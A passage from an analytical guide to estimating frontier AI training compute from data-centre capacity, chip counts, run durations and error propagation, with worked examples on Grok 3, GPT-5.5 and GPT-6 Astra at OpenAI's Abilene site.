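Comparing Grok 3 with Grok 2 gives another check. Epoch puts Grok 2 at 3.0e25 FLOP, so Musk's factor of ten implies 3.0e26 for Grok 3's pretraining. At the launch six weeks later, the stated factor was 10 to 15, or 3.0e26 to 4.5e26. The higher number may include training after January, or xAI may have rounded differently. The table shows how the total depends on the assumptions.

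| Chips and duration | Format and utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 for 90 days | 16-bit, 40% | 3.0e26 |
| 100,000 for 125 days | 16-bit, 40% | 4.2e26 |
| 100,000 for 90 days | 8-bit, 30% | 4.6e26 |
| 100,000 growing to 174,000 over 125 days | 16-bit, 40% | 5.7e26 |
| 100,000 for 125 days | 8-bit, 30% | 6.4e26 |

The fourth row allows for chips that arrived during the run. If the second 100,000 all started around 17 February, they were six weeks too late for pretraining. But Epoch's timeline has no entry between September and that date, and xAI is unlikely to have switched on so many at once. If they came online evenly from 2 September and joined the run immediately, they would have added 37% to its compute. No public source indicates that they did, and Musk's factor of ten fits better with a run that used no more than the first 100,000.

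xAI is more likely to have used the later chips on Grok 3 after pretraining. According to the launch summary, the model kept improving daily. The trade site R&D World relays Reddit users' guesses that this came from further pretraining on new data or targeted fine-tuning. If xAI had trained the model on 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation from 5 January to 17 February, that would have added 1.4e26 FLOP. Reinforcement learning would have added much less in the same time.

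A range of 3e26 to 6e26 FLOP seems defensible for pretraining alone. The uncertainty is a factor of 1.4 either way, even though the run's site, user, chip type and end date were all public. Most estimates lack some of that information.

### Combining the errors

Suppose a forecaster has estimated a site's IT power within a factor of 1.4, the run's share of it within 1.5, the duration within 1.4 and the utilisation within 1.3, each with 80% confidence. Training compute is the product of these quantities, so the errors multiply. If all four estimates were too low by their full factor, the true total would be 1.4 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.3 = 3.8 times the estimate.

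That is unlikely if the errors are independent, because some will be too high and others too low. On a log scale the errors add instead of multiplying, and the spread of a sum of independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares. If each error is roughly normally distributed on that scale, the combined 80% factor is:

exp(√((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.3)²)) = exp(√(0.113 + 0.164 + 0.113 + 0.069)) = exp(0.678) ≈ 1.97

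The total is thus uncertain by about a factor of two either way.

Suppose a hypothetical first-phase run used two thirds of the capacity of the first two buildings at Abilene, which is 255,000 H100e, for 120 days. In 16-bit at 40% utilisation, its training compute would be 6.8e26 FLOP, with an 80% range from 3.5e26 to 1.3e27. Using 8-bit at the same utilisation would double the estimate, with an 80% range from 6.9e26 to 2.7e27. If both formats are equally likely, the 80% range is about 4.2e26 to 2.2e27. The lower end is slightly less than Grok 4's training compute, and the upper end is more than four times Grok 4's.

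The upper end of the range for the share is 100% of the site, so the calculation leaves a 10% chance of a larger share. A run on one site can't use more than the whole site, but the 10% can represent the chance that other sites contributed. For OpenAI, 10% may be too low. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows the type of chip. Where that is uncertain, as at Horinger, the conversion from power to H100e needs its own error factor.

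The independence assumption is only partly true. A developer that gives a run fewer chips will probably let it last longer, so errors in share and duration tend to offset each other. A correlation of −0.5 between them lowers the combined factor to 1.8. Other errors reinforce each other. If a building opened later than a forecaster believes, the site had less capacity during the run, and the run may also have started later. A forecaster who takes every input from the same optimistic company will tend to overestimate all of them. A correlation of +0.5 between share and duration alone would raise the combined factor to 2.2.

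Better information about a single input helps only modestly. Knowing the exact IT power, for example from a filing like SpaceX's, reduces the factor from 1.97 to 1.80. Exact dates would help equally. Knowing the run's share would reduce it to 1.72, the largest improvement from any single disclosure, but developers rarely publish that number.

When hardware information is missing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The four ranges above imply an average error of a factor of about 1.5 for the site-based method if the format is known. This comparison unfairly favours the site-based method, because its error is calculated from assumed ranges, while Epoch measured the benchmark method's error against known compute.

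The two methods can also give very different estimates. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores, whereas the middle values for the model's cluster and training duration give four times as much. Epoch AI used the cluster and duration to estimate GPT-4.5's cost because it had more evidence about them than about the model's FLOP.

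## Judging whether a run was staged

If a developer releases a large model while its new site is still under construction, a forecaster has to decide how the developer used that site before they can estimate the run's compute. The developer may have pretrained the model there in a growing run or a first-phase run. It may have spread the run over several sites. Or it may have pretrained the model elsewhere and used the new site for customers, experiments or reinforcement learning.

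### What each explanation predicts

In this comparison, a run that starts and ends on the same four finished buildings also counts as a first-phase run, because it adds no chips.

| Evidence | Growing run | First-phase run | Several sites | Pretraining elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Some months after a later block of chips opens | Often before or soon after the next block opens | Not tied to openings at one site | Any date, even before the new site works |
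| Company statements | One site, more chips than its first part holds | One site, no more chips than its first part holds | Several clusters or regions | Another site, or only later training at the new one |
| Links between buildings | Fast links from old to new buildings | None beyond the first part | Fast long-distance links | None needed |
| Chip generations | A mix if later buildings have newer chips | Usually one | Often a mix | Often older chips |
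| Later leasing | Unlikely until the run ends | Possible once the run ends | Unlikely at any site in the run | Possible from the start |

Release dates are most useful for ruling out an explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, before the first building at Abilene was fully working, so the company can't have done much of the model's pretraining there. A model released a year after the first building opens could fit any of the explanations.

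Company statements can be stronger evidence, but "trained" may refer to anything from pretraining to the last round of fine-tuning. Eassa writes in *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA* that OpenAI trained and deployed GPT-5.2 on systems that included GB200 racks and chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Epoch AI lists only Blackwell chips at Abilene, so the Hopper chips must have been elsewhere. But they may have been used only to serve customers, since Eassa's sentence covers both training and deployment.

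A run can grow into a new building only if a fast network connects that building to the old ones. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues) describes a design by OpenAI and its partners that links up to 131,072 chips through two layers of switches. The roughly 100,000 chips in Abilene's first two buildings would fit into one such network, but the 200,000 in four buildings would not. If Abilene uses this design, a run that grew from two buildings to four would have to send traffic between two networks. The paper mentions an extension that forwards traffic between clusters, so OpenAI can probably do this. SpaceX's filing lists separate clusters at Colossus 2, but it isn't clear from the filing whether one run can use them together.

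*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, September 2024) reported that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centers and that OpenAI and Microsoft planned to connect very large campuses across the United States for single runs. A signal through optical fiber takes at least 43 milliseconds to cross the country and return, so chips on opposite coasts would lose time whenever they exchanged gradients. The plans make a run over several sites plausible in 2026, but they are not evidence that any particular model was trained that way.

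A lease to another company can sometimes rule out a site's use in a training run. For example, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, but the run is unlikely to have also used Colossus 1 after Anthropic took over that site.

### Nesov's case for reinforcement learning

Nesov argues that a meaningful part of a new computing system is usually online several months to a year before the bulk of it. Factories and construction crews deliver a large order gradually, over many months and perhaps as long as two years, so the first fifth is ready well before the rest. At Abilene, for example, a quarter of the capacity was working about ten months before the last two buildings opened.

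Nesov thinks this early capacity may be better used for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate answers. A very large model does this efficiently only if its parameters fit into the memory of a group of chips with very fast links between them. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has about 14 terabytes of such memory, while Nvidia's older eight-chip servers have 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes. A large model generates answers more slowly on the older servers, so fewer training steps fit into a few months. Even a small part of the new system may therefore do as much reinforcement learning as most of the old one, which is already in use for other work.

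The difference in hardware may matter less than this suggests. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model describes generating answers on units of 320 older chips in 40 servers, so good engineering can partly make up for small servers. OpenAI also used some of its GB200 capacity for pretraining, and Araujo and colleagues report jobs on 50,000 and 75,000 chips. Nesov's argument is a good reason to take the fourth explanation seriously, but it can't show what a developer did with its first buildings.

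A site may also be used for experiments. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculates how many runs of GPT-4's size a site could complete each month and notes that larger sites allow both more experiments and larger final runs. A site busy with training may therefore be running dozens of jobs without training the next flagship model.

### What OpenAI has said about Abilene

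OpenAI has linked two models to the Abilene site. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (29 April 2026), it said it had trained GPT-5.5 there on GB200 systems. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) dates the model's release to 23 April. Oracle's post from the day before suggests that only two of the site's eight buildings were working by then. If OpenAI meant pretraining, the run was almost certainly staged.

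It is harder to tell whether that run grew. The 50,000-chip and 75,000-chip jobs ran on the same cluster. If the cluster is at Abilene, where one building holds about 50,000 chips, the larger job would have needed two buildings, but the paper doesn't name the location. The jobs could be two stages of one growing run, but they could just as well be separate runs.

OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that the company had to reboot four switches while training "a recent frontier model for ChatGPT and Codex". Araujo and colleagues describe four such reboots during the larger job, which used 75,000 chips. That job therefore probably pretrained a model already in use by May 2026, and GPT-5.5 is the obvious candidate. But OpenAI also trains models on GB200 systems at Microsoft's Fairwater, so the job may have run there. NVIDIA describes both sites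 as built for training and deploying frontier models.

The second model is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said Astra came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. The site is presumably Abilene, where at most six buildings were working by the release.

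It is less clear what those chips were used for. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was a new pretraining run. Brockman declined to discuss internal details, but said it was the first run OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits advances in pretraining and reinforcement learning but gives no chip count, site or dates for the run. In Astra's system card, OpenAI attributes part of the model's better behaviour to the composition of its pretraining data. Astra therefore probably involved a new pretraining run, though OpenAI may have used the 100,000 chips mostly for reinforcement learning.

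The launch statement's round figure of "more than 100,000" chips is also too imprecise to show whether a third building took part. At 50,000 chips per building, two buildings would hold 100,000, so the literal wording would suggest a third. But Epoch's capacity figure for the first two buildings corresponds to about 101,000 chips, which would fit the statement without a third.

OpenAI's legal disclosures don't help much either. Its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* puts the text data at more than 10 trillion tokens, the top bracket on the form. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, would fall into the same bracket.

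### A timing bound for GPT-6 Astra

Although the dates of Astra's pretraining are not public, a forecaster can assume some and calculate the most compute that Abilene could have supplied between them. Suppose pretraining began on 24 December 2025, when building 2 opened, and ended about 1 June 2026. The site had 255,000 H100e for the first 150 days and 509,000 for the last nine:

255,000 × 150/30 + 509,000 × 9/30 ≈ 1,428,000 H100e-months

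At the standard rate of 1e21 FLOP per H100e-month, this comes to about 1.4e27 FLOP.

This figure is an upper bound if those dates are right, the run used no other site, and its chips worked at the standard rate. The run's actual compute could have been far lower. Transformer quotes a similar calculation by Epoch's You that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. At the standard rate, 200,000 H100s would need five months for such a run, about as long as the hypothetical run lasted.

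If pretraining ended on 1 June, three months would remain for later training and tests. That seems reasonable, since Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing. Pretraining could also have ended later. *GPT 6*, a page on the tracking site LifeArchitect.ai, puts the start of training around January and the end of pretraining around July. Each additional month on four buildings would raise the bound by about 5e26 FLOP, while ending on 1 May instead of 1 June would lower it to 1.1e27 FLOP.

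The start date is at least as uncertain, because GPT-5.5 also used Abilene. If GPT-5.5's pretraining ended six weeks before release, as Grok 3's did, OpenAI could have used the whole site for Astra from 12 March. If GPT-5.5 occupied the site until its release, the earliest possible date is 23 April. The table shows the bound for each start date.

| Pretraining ends | Start on 24 December | Start on 12 March | Start on 23 April |
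|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 1.4e27 | 0.8e27 | 0.4e27 |
| 1 July | 1.9e27 | 1.3e27 | 0.9e27 |
| 1 August | 2.5e27 | 1.8e27 | 1.4e27 |

The highest figure is six times the lowest, even though they are all based on the same capacity timeline for the site. The two models could also have shared the site. If GPT-5.5 used 75,000 of the 100,000 chips until 12 March and Astra used the rest, the bound for 1 June would be 9e26.

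The uncertain opening dates of buildings 3 and 4 matter less. If they opened right after Oracle's April post, the original bound rises to 1.7e27, and if they weren't working by June, it falls slightly, to 1.35e27. Training with 8-bit numbers could double every figure in the table, and the bound would be invalid if the run also used chips at another site.

OpenAI's claim that this was its largest run doesn't narrow the range much, because even the lowest figure in the table is above 2.6e26 FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4.5 based on the middle values for its cluster and training time. Epoch AI had also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

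### Updating the probabilities

A forecaster can combine the evidence by giving each of the four explanations a starting probability, then multiplying it by how likely each piece of evidence would be if that explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of the four products gives the new probabilities. The numbers below are invented to show the method on Astra, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

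| | Growing run | First-phase run | Several sites | Pretraining elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Images show a partly finished site | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI names its Texas site | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI gives more than 100,000 GPUs | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 used Abilene before Astra | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Final probability | 42% | 33% | 9% | 16% |

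The satellite images don't help distinguish the four explanations because they fit all of them equally well. Astra's release date could have the same row of numbers as the images, since any of the four was possible by September 2026. The images still help bound the timing, and they could rule out pretraining at a site that wasn't working yet.

OpenAI's mention of a single site changes the probabilities most. After that row, the growing run and the first-phase run each have a 40% probability, and the other two explanations share the remaining 20%. Pretraining elsewhere is still possible because the statement may refer to reinforcement learning.

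The chip count favours a growing run, since the first two buildings hold barely 100,000 chips. GPT-5.5's use of the site is slight evidence against one. A growing run had to start before buildings 3 and 4 opened, when GPT-5.5 may still have needed the first two. A first-phase run could have started on all four buildings in late May.

The order of the two leading explanations isn't robust. A first-phase run on four buildings could easily have used more than 100,000 chips. A forecaster who finds that likely might raise the 0.4 in the table to 0.7, which would put the first-phase run ahead by 47% to 33%. With either value, the two kinds of staged run have a combined probability of 75% to 80%.

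Nesov's argument concerns what developers tend to do with early capacity, so it belongs in the starting probabilities. If pretraining elsewhere starts at 40% and each of the others at 20%, its final probability is 27% instead of 16%. The two kinds of staged run still add up to 64%.

The example also assumes that only one of the explanations can be true, but a run spread over several sites could also grow during training. A forecaster who thinks this is likely should add a column for that combination.

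### Common mistakes

Companies often announce capacity long before it works. In April 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States, with more than 3 gigawatts added in the previous 90 days. Abilene's working IT power stayed at 206 megawatts throughout those 90 days. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, mentioned plans for 400,000 GPUs when Astra came out. That is about the number planned for all eight buildings at Abilene. Nesov had estimated that the full site could train a model with about 4e27 FLOP, but applying that figure to Astra would count buildings that opened too late to help train it.

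A finished exterior can mislead in the same way. Buildings 3 and 4 already looked complete on 24 March, and counting them from that date would raise the 1.4e27 bound by more than a third.

Forecasters can also confuse a site's owner with its user. A search for sites that OpenAI owns would miss Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips, and Fairwater, which belongs to Microsoft.

Construction dates are a poor guide to training dates as well. Crews began clearing land at Abilene 27 months before Astra's release, so treating the start of construction as the start of training would imply a run of more than two years. Even the date a building opened gives only the earliest time a run could have used all the building's chips.

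Several reports may also repeat a single source. Axios and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* both relay OpenAI's statement about 100,000 GPUs in Texas. If a forecaster counted that statement as three independent confirmations of the site in the example, the combined probability of the two explanations that don't involve a single-site run at Abilene would fall from 20% to 2% at that step. Huang's similar chip count adds a little evidence, since Nvidia supplied the chips, but he may have taken the number from OpenAI. PC Gamer also refers to his figure as 100,000 server racks, which would mean 7.2 million chips, 18 times as many as OpenAI's full site would hold.

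Weak reports can spread wrong model names and unverified dates. AutoKaam's *2M-Token GPT-6 Torches Anthropic's Lead* (2026) reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining "GPT-6", codenamed Spud, at Abilene on 24 March. It attributed this to an analysis site, LifeArchitect.ai and "multiple AI research trackers". OpenAI released Spud a month later as GPT-5.5. A forecaster who believed the report would have matched the date to the wrong model, and could have concluded that Astra's pretraining ended before buildings 3 and 4 opened.
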